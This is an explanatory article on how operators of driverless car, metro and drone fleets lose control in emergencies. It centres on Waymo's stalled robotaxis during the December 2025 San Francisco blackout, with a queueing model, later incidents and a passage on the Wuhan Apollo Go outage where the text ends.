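# Loss of operator control over automated vehicle and drone fleets in emergencies, and who answers for what they do

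## Who controls an automated fleet, and what losing control means

An automated vehicle fleet is a group of cars, buses, trains or drones that drive or fly with nobody at the controls and are run as a single service by one company or public agency. A small staff in an operations centre, often in another city and sometimes on another continent, oversees hundreds or thousands of vehicles. The fleet depends on that staff, on software that all the vehicles share, and on mobile networks. A large emergency, such as an earthquake, a flood or a long power cut, can disable all three within the same hour. Engineers, city authorities and lawyers must all then deal with what the vehicles do and who answers for it.

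In most recorded cases, fleets stopped where they should not have and got in the way. The idea that a city's buses, trains and drones could jointly carry out an emergency plan that no person issued is a thought experiment, and nobody has documented a real instance.

### The machines and how many there are

The engineering body SAE International sorts road vehicles into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016, which supplies most of the field's vocabulary. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but its driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on demand. Driverless taxis and buses are Level 4. Their software does all of the driving, and when it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop) without help from anyone aboard. These requirements apply only within the vehicle's operational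 design domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of that term, which is essentially the conditions for which engineers built the system, such as certain places, hours, weather and types of road. A taxi that can drive in sunny Phoenix may be unable to drive on a snowy mountain pass, and this does not mean it is faulty. Level 5 vehicles have no such limits.

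Urban railways have a separate scale, the Grades of Automation. At Grade 4, trains run with no staff aboard, as they have in Lille since 1983. The control centre of a modern metro controls every metre of a train's journey because the train moves only as far as the signalling computer currently permits, whereas a robotaxi needs no new permission to turn into the next street. Drone fleets fall somewhere between the two. Delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing plan flights in software, and one person supervises many aircraft, typically with a few commands (hold, turn back, land) and no manual flight controls.

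The larger road fleets now have thousands of vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the biggest in the United States, put its fleet at 3,000 in February in *Advice, not control* (2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 4,000 by October. It also relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of the cars are in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

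The Chinese companies are not far behind. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's equivalent filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles a month later, more than 2,300 of them robotaxis. The rest include street sweepers and small buses, and the bus at Zurich airport now runs with no safety operator aboard. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

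Counts like these deserve some suspicion. *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), a tally of the Texas state register by the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, lists 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo ones on 11 November. But the Bloomberg estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities, from ten weeks earlier, total about 500. Growth may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably cars in depots, since registration only allows a company to run a car without a driver. The number that matters in an emergency is how many vehicles are on the streets at that moment, and companies seldom publish it.

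### An ordinary trip, and who can do what

Suppose a passenger books a Waymo ride across San Francisco on a quiet afternoon. The manufacturer and the regulators settled most of what will happen on the ride months earlier. The manufacturer's role is split between Waymo, which writes the driving software and fits it to the cars, and the carmakers, Jaguar and the Chinese group Geely. Waymo set the operational design domain (the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive themselves) and the rules for handling problems such as a broken traffic light. It can also change those rules for every car at once with a software update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission granted the permits and can withdraw them.

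When a passenger requests a ride in the app, a dispatcher picks a car and sends it. The dispatcher is mostly a program, overseen by a few people who can close off a district or hold cars back. In Austin and Atlanta, customers book Waymo's cars through Uber, so Uber does part of this job. The fleet operator, whoever runs the vehicles day to day, charges and cleans the cars, sends crews to recover them, and decides each day whether the service runs.

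Waymo states that its remote staff do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. If the software meets something it cannot resolve alone, such as a lane that may or may not be closed, it sends a query to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers. The network provider carries the images and the answer but does not control the trip. If its masts go down, the query reaches nobody. After a collision, or when a fire crew needs the car moved, Waymo's Event Response Team takes over. This team is based only in the United States and has extra certification for working with emergency services. A police officer at the scene has legal authority over the street but no screen or button for moving the car.

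Waymo keeps most of these jobs in-house, while some other companies split them with partners. Outside China, WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support, and local partners pay for the vehicles and run them. In Spain, it shares a single Level 4 licence with Uber and AVOMO. Under such an arrangement, the person who can see through the car's cameras may well work for a different company from the person who can send a recovery truck.

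### Remote assistance and remote driving

J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, and who controls a car depends on which is in use. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives the vehicle information or advice when its software meets a situation it cannot manage, but the software keeps driving. The assistant might confirm that a traffic signal is not working or set a few waypoints with a mouse, and the car works out the steering. In remote driving, the distant person brakes, accelerates and steers in real time, and the car needs no driving software.

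Waymo wrote to Senator Ed Markey that it has never used remote driving on the road, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The letter did mention that some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, though as of February they had done so only in training. Tesla, by contrast, told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which collects the replies of seven American companies.

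Those replies also give figures for latency, the delay between car and staff. Waymo's is about 150 milliseconds one way from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. May Mobility gave 100 to 140 on average and 500 at worst, Nuro gave 200, and Zoox put its worst case at 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, though Tesla is the one that drives remotely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph a car covers four metres in that time, so the remote driver sees a picture four metres out of date, and the correction arrives late by a similar amount. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph the distance is about 1.3 metres, which is presumably the reason for the limit. A delay of that size usually matters little for advice, because an answer such as "Yes, that lane is closed" stays true for a while. But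 nobody has established, in research or in federal rules, how much delay is acceptable for remote assistance.

In February Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. Half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some cars are always charging or parked, so the number of cars in traffic per person must be a little lower. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides come to about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each person on duty. If every ride produced one query, staff would have less than two minutes for each.

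That evidently works on a normal day, either because most rides produce no query or because most queries take seconds. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, because all seven refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff step in. Operators have a commercial incentive to use fewer people per car. Longport reported that Wang Haojun, Pony AI's finance chief, named the remote assistance ratio and scale as what counts in running Level 4 fleets.

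Remote help is used most in the places where losing it does the most damage. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that comes to a construction site outside its operational design domain. A person guides it in remotely, but the connection degrades halfway through and the person can no longer steer the car properly. The software was not designed for these conditions, so nobody can count on it to make a proper stop. They call this an undefined state, in which the car might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

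### Three abilities

Operator control can be divided into three abilities: knowing what the fleet is doing, getting a command carried out, and having the authority to give that command. Engineers tend to define control more narrowly. For Brettin and colleagues, a vehicle has lost controllability when it is no longer possible to interact with it so as to reach a desired location, which covers the second ability but not the third. The wider definition is useful because a fleet operator can lose any one of these abilities and keep the others.

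A fleet operator can lose track of what its cars are doing before it loses the ability to command them. Data does not travel equally well in both directions. At Motional, it takes 300 milliseconds to get from the car to staff and only 80 to get back. If the slower direction failed altogether, the operator could still broadcast an order to pull over, and the cars would comply, but nobody in the operations centre could see whether forty of them had stopped in front of a fire station. The operator can also lose track even when every link works, because 70 people cannot watch the camera feeds of 3,000 cars.

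In the opposite case, a staff member has a perfect live view of a car blocking a junction and full authority to move it. Under pure remote assistance, that person can only suggest a way out. If the software finds no path that passes its own checks, the car stays put until someone reaches it in person. The car also stays put if the street ahead is full, even when the software has received and accepted the command.

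An operator can lose the authority to run its fleet while keeping the technical ability to do so. In 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian, and regulators revoked the company's permit, according to the Cyprus Mail. The decision didn't affect Cruise's cameras or data links, so the company could still see and command its cars, but it no longer had the right to send them out. A police cordon has the same effect on a smaller scale. The operator can see its cars inside the closed district and knows how to get them out, but isn't allowed to move them.

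All three abilities come in degrees. A two-second gap doesn't matter to a dispatcher, but it matters a great deal to someone steering remotely. A company may control 2,900 of its 3,000 cars but not the other 100. Loss of operator control therefore means the loss of at least one ability, over enough vehicles and for long enough that the fleet operator cannot do what the situation requires. Deciding what is "enough" and what the situation "requires" takes judgement that no formula can replace.

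### Defects, hijackings and ordinary autonomy

Losing control of a fleet is different from having a broken vehicle, though the two are readily confused. A car with failing brakes is dangerous, but its operator may still have all three abilities if staff can see the warning and order the car off the road, and it slowly pulls over. A fleet with no faulty parts can be wholly out of control because the network is down. The difference matters because a repair or recall can fix a faulty vehicle but won't restore control when the network fails. The two problems overlap when the fault is in software that every vehicle shares.

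In a hostile takeover, the company still has authority over the fleet but can no longer control it. The attacker commands the fleet, can probably see its camera feeds, and is an obvious person to blame. The harder cases are emergencies in which the operator loses control and nobody else gains it.

A Level 4 car is designed to cross a city without human instructions, so their absence does not show that its operator has lost control. An operations centre controls its fleet as long as its staff could intervene if they wanted to, even if they send no instructions. It loses control when its links to the cars fail, though a pedestrian watching the cars go by would see no difference.

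### A drone that flies home and a car that discards advice

Two cases are hard to classify under the definition. In the first, a delivery drone loses its data link in mid-flight (known in aviation as lost link), waits for a preset interval, then flies back to its base and lands, as programmed. Nothing broke, and one could argue that the fleet operator never lost control, because the drone followed the operator's own standing order to fly home.

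The argument is partly right, but it confuses choosing the return route with flying it. The person who decided on or authorised the route in advance is the issuer of the plan. During the flight, the staff could estimate where the drone was, but they could not check its position or change anything. If a rescue helicopter had crossed the route, nobody could have turned the drone aside. Operator control therefore did lapse, although no harm resulted, and the plan had an issuer throughout. Both findings matter because a plan can still have an issuer long after anyone is able to change it.

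The second case is a car that receives a suggestion from a remote assistant and does not act on it. Waymo presents the software's freedom to use or reject this advice as a feature. The human's knowledge and the link are both intact, but the car does not do what the human wanted. Whether this is a loss of control depends on what else the human can do. If the fleet operator can also give an order that the software must obey (stop, stay, go out of service), it has given up the final decision on one manoeuvre but still controls the trip, and the rejection is autonomy working as intended. If no such order exists, the operator never had the second ability over that car and so cannot lose it. Regulators might care more about that missing ability than about any later loss of control.

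A remote assistant can in practice determine what a car does, even if the assistant's input is labeled "advice." All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous guidance. Yet federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The error may have come from outdated images or a human mistake; the Office raises both possibilities but cannot say whether either was the cause. One incident does not show how often the software fails to reject bad guidance.

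Controlling a fleet is different from answering for what it does, which can involve accountability, liability or both. Accountability is an obligation to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Either can exist without the other. After a robotaxi crash, an insurer can pay in full without anyone explaining why the car did what it did. The head of a transit agency may have to face an angry public hearing about a stalled metro but owe nobody any money. Accountability was at its weakest with Senator Markey's letters, because a single senator cannot compel an answer. The companies replied but withheld the number he most wanted. Either duty can also fall on someone who had no control at the time. The drone's owner may well have to pay for a greenhouse that the drone hits on its way home, although nobody on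 the staff could do anything about it at the moment of impact.

### What an emergency changes

A ratio of one person to 43 cars is tolerable because cars normally run into trouble at different times, with roadworks in one street and a double-parked van in another. But when an emergency knocks out the traffic lights across a district, many cars send the same query within minutes, as Waymo's did when a substation fire blacked out about a third of San Francisco in December 2025. People who would otherwise walk or take the train also want a ride out. Demand for vehicles and staff attention therefore rises just as supply is about to fall.

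An emergency can weaken several parts of control at once. The power cut that puts out the traffic lights also leaves phone masts on batteries, which run down while people across the area are trying to call home on the remaining capacity. That reduces the operator's knowledge of the fleet and its command over it. Roads fill or close, so a recovery crew cannot reach a stopped car, and a car that has received a correct answer from the operator has nowhere to drive. Police and fire services take charge of the streets, which shifts authority to people who may have no channel to the fleet. On an unattended metro, the same power cut can leave a train in a tunnel with passengers but no staff aboard. Drones avoid road traffic, but they share the air with rescue helicopters.

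Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters after the San Francisco blackout, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." He wants regulators to make companies prove that they can handle an earthquake. In the Cyprus Mail article that quotes him, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Extra staff would help in a blackout if the phone network still worked, because they could answer more queries. If an earthquake brought down the phone masts, they would receive nothing from the vehicles.

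## Too many requests for help at once

The best-documented case of a driverless fleet running short of human help happened during the San Francisco blackout of Saturday, 20 December 2025. At about 2:15 p.m., the fire department was called to a burning substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local power company. The blackout began fifteen minutes later and cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city according to Fortune (2025). PG&E was still restoring power on Monday.

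### From the substation fire to the tow trucks

The first complaint about a stalled Waymo reached 311, San Francisco's non-emergency line, within moments of the blackout, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). It came from the corner of Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard, where the traffic light had gone dark. Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars in the city at the time. The blackout also forced BART and the city's light rail to cut service (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, Axios, 2025), so some people who would have gone home by rail had a reason to call a car.

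Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Usually the car then continues by itself, but sometimes it first sends a remote assistant what Waymo calls a confirmation check and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. On 20 December, so many cars sent them that the assistants fell behind. Cars without an answer stayed where they were with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the junction.

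Waymo and the city disagree about how soon this began. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026 that the cars had coped at first and that the trouble came as the outage lasted into the evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the same hearing that problems had started almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The 311 records partly support both accounts. They show one call at 2:30, then 20 reports of Waymos impeding traffic between 4:30 and just after 10 p.m. One caller said a bus took almost 15 minutes to cross a single intersection because a Waymo was in the way.

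Waymo runs a hotline for police, fire crews and dispatchers. Carroll's department called it 31 times, and one of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge of requests that left cars blocking streets while they waited for help, according to a summary of the hearing by the county transportation authority, the SFCTA.

At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who was in the emergency department's offices, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of her cars was keeping a fire truck from a fire on Grant Avenue in Chinatown. He sent five such messages in three hours. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the texts, and its article, reprinted by Mass Transit as *CA* (2026), reports that Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., apparently without telling the mayor. His first messages received a thumbs-up emoji. At 8:24, after they spoke by phone, Mawakana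 wrote that before 7 p.m. her teams had cleared the locations he had reported and had said they would let him know. She added that every car had either pulled over or was returning to base.

It's unclear who decided to withdraw the cars. Lurie told reporters on the Monday that he had asked Waymo to take them off the road immediately and that the company had complied. In its post, Waymo attributed the pause to the length of the outage and the city's advice that residents stay off the streets. At the hearing, its staff added that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. These accounts may all be true, but no record of the phone call has been published, so nobody outside the two offices can tell whether it came before or after the decision at six.

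Waymo directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves so they would not add to traffic. Tow truck operators told Axios they were hauling Waymos for hours before the service resumed on Sunday.

### The numbers

Within days, Waymo volunteered that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. (These must be crossings rather than separate traffic lights, since a third of San Francisco has far fewer than 7,000 lights.) It took longer to disclose how many cars got stuck. On 9 January, Waymo's representative, Jack Stoddard, declined to give the California Public Utilities Commission that number, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. An administrative law judge put the question in writing, and Waymo (2026) filed a response. By the March hearing, the supervisors had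 the company's own count of 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

That figure counts stops, but several accounts report it as a number of cars. The SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo did not have that many in the city. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m. That works out to about two long stops per car.

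If most of the long stops happened at dark signals, the two figures imply that roughly one crossing in five involved a wait of two minutes or more (23 percent if the 7,000 crossings include the delayed ones, 19 percent if they don't). Waymo has not published this rate, and some of those stops may have had more to do with jammed streets than with dark signals. Even so, Waymo's statement that its cars "occasionally" ask for confirmation describes an ordinary day better than this one.

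Waymo and the SFCTA give slightly different counts of the cars that had to be retrieved. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The SFCTA counts at least 63, including the two that first responders moved. By either count, about 96 percent of the long stops ended with the car driving away, which is evidence against any explanation in which the cars broke down or permanently lost contact.

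Stoddard spoke in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. The SFCTA lists at least three. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. The summary omits where the ambulance was going and what happened to the patient, so the 40 minutes is only a reported figure for now. Police also had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections, according to Futurism. Fast Company has since obtained data from the city's Traffic Management Center, and Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026), which relays its findings, describes a continuing drain on city resources. This evidence concerns the everyday burden of robotaxis more than the totals for 20 December.

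### A queue in which waiting cars send no requests

A small model shows how a fleet can go from almost no waiting to a citywide jam. Its inputs are illustrative, because Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area and 40 assistants are free to help them. Each answer takes one minute, so together the assistants can give 2,400 answers an hour. Each car drives until it reaches a situation it can't resolve, then stops and sends one request. It doesn't send another until it has received an answer and driven on.

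This makes the queue different from the one at an ordinary call centre. If 50 people a minute ring a call centre that can answer 40, the backlog grows by ten a minute, reaches 600 after an hour and keeps growing. In a robotaxi fleet, each car that joins the queue leaves one fewer on the road to send requests, so the backlog levels off once the cars still moving send requests only as fast as the assistants can answer them.

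Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, can be used to calculate how many cars are stopped at a time. It states that the average number of things in a system (L) equals the rate at which they pass through it (λ) times the average time each one spends there (W), or L = λW. Suppose each of the 800 cars sends a request after every 16 minutes of driving. If all of them were moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, but the assistants can handle only 40. The assistants are therefore always busy and release 40 cars a minute, each of which then drives for 16 minutes. By Little's law, 40 × 16 = 640 cars are driving, and the other 160 are stopped. Applying the law to the stopped cars gives 160 = 40 × W, so each is stopped for 4 minutes, including 3 minutes waiting for an assistant and 1 minute being helped.

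If the blackout worsens until each moving car requests help every 4 minutes, the assistants still release 40 cars a minute, so 40 × 4 = 160 cars are driving and 640 are stopped. Each stopped car waits 640 ÷ 40 = 16 minutes.

In both cases, each car gets one answer every 20 minutes (800 cars divided by 40 answers a minute) and blocks a street for whatever part of that time it isn't driving. The assistants give 2,400 answers an hour either way, so a manager who watched only that number couldn't tell a fleet with 160 stopped cars from one with 640.

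Overload also sets in abruptly. If each car asked for help every 19 minutes, the assistants could just keep up, and 40 cars would be stopped at any moment, each for the minute it takes to get an answer. This ignores chance bunching of requests, which would add some waiting. Shortening the interval to 16 minutes would quadruple the number of stopped cars. Stopped cars would probably shorten the interval further, because a dark junction full of stationary vehicles is harder to interpret than an empty one.

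The figures so far assume that every answer frees a car. But in the videos from that Saturday, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, singled out as striking in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Suppose an assistant tells a car it may go while another Waymo is blocking it. By the time the way is clear, the scene has changed and the car sends a new request. If one in five answers is wasted this way, the assistants free only 32 cars a minute, and a car gets a useful answer every 25 minutes instead of every 20. The car spends the extra five minutes standing still, so a stop grows from 4 minutes to 9 in the 16-minute case and from 16 to 21 in the 4-minute case.

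A car that waits behind another one without sending another request does less harm than one might expect, because the queue for the assistants gets shorter in the meantime. In the 16-minute case, each released car could wait like this for three minutes before the total number of stopped cars changed. Answering cars that can't use the answer does more harm, as happens when assistants deal with the fourth car in a line before the one at the front.

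The same arithmetic shows what more staff or fewer cars would do.

| Illustrative case | A moving car sends a request every 16 minutes | A moving car sends a request every 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 40 assistants | 160 cars stand, 4 minutes each | 640 cars stand, 16 minutes each |
| Same, with one answer in five wasted | 288 cars, 9 minutes | 672 cars, 21 minutes |
| 800 cars, 80 assistants | 47 cars, 1 minute | 480 cars, 6 minutes |
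| 400 cars, 40 assistants | 24 cars, 1 minute | 240 cars, 6 minutes |

These rows do not estimate what happened on 20 December. Even the 16-minute case produces 2,400 stops an hour, while Waymo counted 1,593 long stops in the whole outage. The real overload must have been briefer or less severe than the model's, or the assistants took much longer than a minute over each answer, which would mean fewer but longer stops. Waymo could settle this by publishing how long the stops lasted, but at the hearing its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

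### Staff, software or management

Waymo attributes the backlog to a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, and in the model such a spike could cause one. But Waymo's figures are also consistent with other causes. Between 2:30 and 6 p.m., 40 assistants giving one answer a minute could have given 8,400 answers, more than one for each of the roughly 7,000 dark signals the cars crossed that whole day. A staff shortage explains the backlog only if the requests came in bunches, the answers were slow, or far fewer than 40 assistants were available to San Francisco. Any of these is possible. The assistants were also serving Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta that afternoon.

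Smith wrote before Waymo had published its account, and he offered three guesses. One was that the power cut had taken down wireless communications, in which case the cars could not have received help however many people were on duty. A Waymo spokesperson gave this some support on the Monday, telling Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The post that Waymo published the next day doesn't mention connectivity. A complete loss of communications is unlikely, since nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove off and Waymo was able to tell its fleet to pull over. Slow or patchy connections in parts of the city would fit the facts and would make each answer take longer.

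His second guess was that the assistants got through, but the cars' software rejected all their advice. No public evidence shows that this happened on 20 December. But according to KQED, Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the hearing that Waymo's remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them. The software may be rejecting the staff's advice in those cases, or the car may simply have nowhere to go.

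Smith also suspected that the company had no good way to sort requests once they outnumbered the people answering them. He has seen this weakness across the industry, and he warned that bad sorting can cause much longer delays than the shortage alone would. The wasted answers in the model are one way this could happen. According to the SFCTA, Waymo has since told the supervisors that it created a triage-type system for prioritising operational issues. A company doesn't usually build such a system if it already has one that works, so this guess looks the best supported of the three, though "operational issues" could refer to hotline calls as much as to cars.

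Missy Cummings wants federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff. She told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that people should be there when the system does not respond as it should. In the model, doubling the number of assistants clears the queue if cars request help every 16 minutes, but leaves 480 cars stopped if they request it every 4 minutes. Backup staff would therefore help most at the beginning, and they would have to be at their screens within minutes. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo already has ways to increase remote assistance as demand rises. Whatever measures it had in December were not enough, and his colleague Sam Cooper, who manages incident response, could not say how many people the company had added since.

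Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on assistants in the Philippines to judge a San Francisco emergency. Jain answered that their location had made no difference, and he is probably right about that. According to Waymo's own figures, assistants abroad have about a tenth of a second more delay each way than those in the United States, which is negligible compared with a wait of several minutes.

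The fault may also lie less with the cars or the number of assistants than with Waymo's management. The software did roughly what Waymo had written it to do, but the company kept the service running after the power failed. At four o'clock, an hour and a half into the blackout, its press office was telling the Chronicle that the service continued. Cooper defended the company at the hearing by saying that its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress. That is a fair reason to finish trips, but it doesn't explain accepting new ones. In the model, halving the number of cars shortens the waits as much as doubling the staff, and it leaves half as many cars in the road. Waymo could have begun reducing the number of cars by mid-afternoon without hiring anyone.

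Cummings and the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman both want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. The model supports their case, because several hundred stopped robotaxis would block a city's road network, while ten would only be a nuisance. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed assistants and lost communications. Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help may not qualify as Level 4.

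William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without confirmation. This is the cheapest remedy in the model. If each car sent a request only once an hour, 40 assistants would have time to spare and about 13 cars would be stopped at any moment. But Waymo had a reason for requiring confirmation. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some of the dark intersections that Saturday, and a car that treats such an intersection as an ordinary four-way stop may drive through an officer's signal.

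Waymo has nonetheless moved towards Riggs's position. Jain said the company can now tell its whole fleet that a region has lost power, and cars that then meet a dark signal need not contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also revised how its operations team responds to outages, improved its staffing for large incidents, and gave its hotline dispatchers more training. Cooper told the hearing that a line of communication would now always be open during large-scale events (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). He would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software, which both the emergency and fire departments had recommended.

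### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. When the show ended, they all tried to leave. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic around the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge, and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* describes videos of Waymos in long lines and stuck in a roundabout.

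Robotaxis don't deserve all the blame for the jam. The city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that night, including half-mile queues for buses, and Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures. But one incident looks a lot like what happened in December. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), citing the Chronicle, reports that a disabled Waymo stood at Lake and Arguello streets and a line of other Waymos waited behind it instead of driving around. Human drivers queued behind them into the Presidio until, one at a time, they realised the Waymos weren't going to move.

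None of these accounts mentions dark traffic lights, so Waymo's main fix after the blackout, the outage notice to the fleet, did not apply. The evening suggests that Waymo has not yet learned the broader lesson, which is to keep cars out of places where they will get stuck and to stop one stalled car from holding up the next. Waymo had months of warning about the date and the crowd, but none about the substation fire.

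The flat batteries were a new problem. A car in a jam uses little energy to move, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning presumably keep drawing power. An assistant can release a waiting car with an answer that takes a minute, but a car with a flat battery needs a truck, which has to come through the same traffic. A car that waits too long for advice can therefore end up needing a crew.

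Contact with the city may have improved. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it had worked closely with San Francisco's Emergency Operations Center, and there is no report of dispatchers being kept on hold for an hour, which by then would have broken a new state law. But the mayor wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). An override lets a police officer or firefighter move a stopped car without waiting for a remote assistant to become free. The mayor asked for overrides that work and for proof that the companies can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies. Its reply, as ABC7 reports it, did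 not address the overrides.

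## One fault that affects the whole fleet

In a common-cause failure, one fault or event disables many vehicles at once because they all depend on the same thing. It would stop a car even if no others were on the road. The Waymos in the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, got stuck because so many of them requested help at once, and a lone car would probably have driven on within minutes.

More staff or fewer cars will shorten a queue, but neither will restore a failed server. Backup hardware may not help either. Suppose a car has two computers, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if both run the same software and the fault is in that software, the second computer provides no protection.

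The two kinds of failure often occur together. The San Francisco overload began with a shared event, the power cut. A shared fault can also strand a hundred cars, whose passengers then all ring the same helpline, as seems to have happened in Wuhan.

### What the vehicles share

Cloud services are programs on remote servers that assign trips, collect each vehicle's status and pass queries to staff. The harm a server fault does depends on what the cars need the server for. If they need it only to receive the next booking, passengers finish their rides and few people notice, but if they need regular replies to keep driving, every car stops where it is. The same is true of a fault in the mobile network. Adding a second carrier's SIM card gives little protection if both carriers' masts run off the same local power supply.

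Every car also carries its own copy of the same software and maps. An error in them can go unnoticed until the cars meet the conditions that trigger it. Baidu's Apollo Go suspended operations in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A company can send each update to a few cars first, which catches errors that show up quickly but not those triggered only by rare events.

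Satellite positioning can fail across a whole district if someone jams the signal. A robotaxi can check its position against its sensor readings and stored map, while a drone over open water has much less to check against. A failure of the charging supply takes longer to have an effect, because the cars drive on for hours before running low at roughly the same time. Many manufacturers keep a remote connection to the vehicles they have sold, and one mistake sent over it can reach the fleets of several operators.

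Sharing also makes fleets cheap to run and quick to repair, since one update can correct every car.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan has Baidu's largest Apollo Go fleet in China. At about 8:30 on the evening of Tuesday 31 March, a woman surnamed Zhou got into one of its cars there. Warnings of a problem kept appearing, with advice not to open the door, and after just over ten minutes the car stopped on an elevated road, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that the traffic police received calls from 8:57 about Apollo Go cars stopped in the road.

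A man surnamed Lu sat for nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. Half an hour into his wait, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue", according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Whenever he rang the number on the rear-seat screen, the call cut off. He eventually got through on the general hotline, and staff promised him a specialist. When the specialist had not come after almost an hour, he rang the police, who arrived at about 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver.

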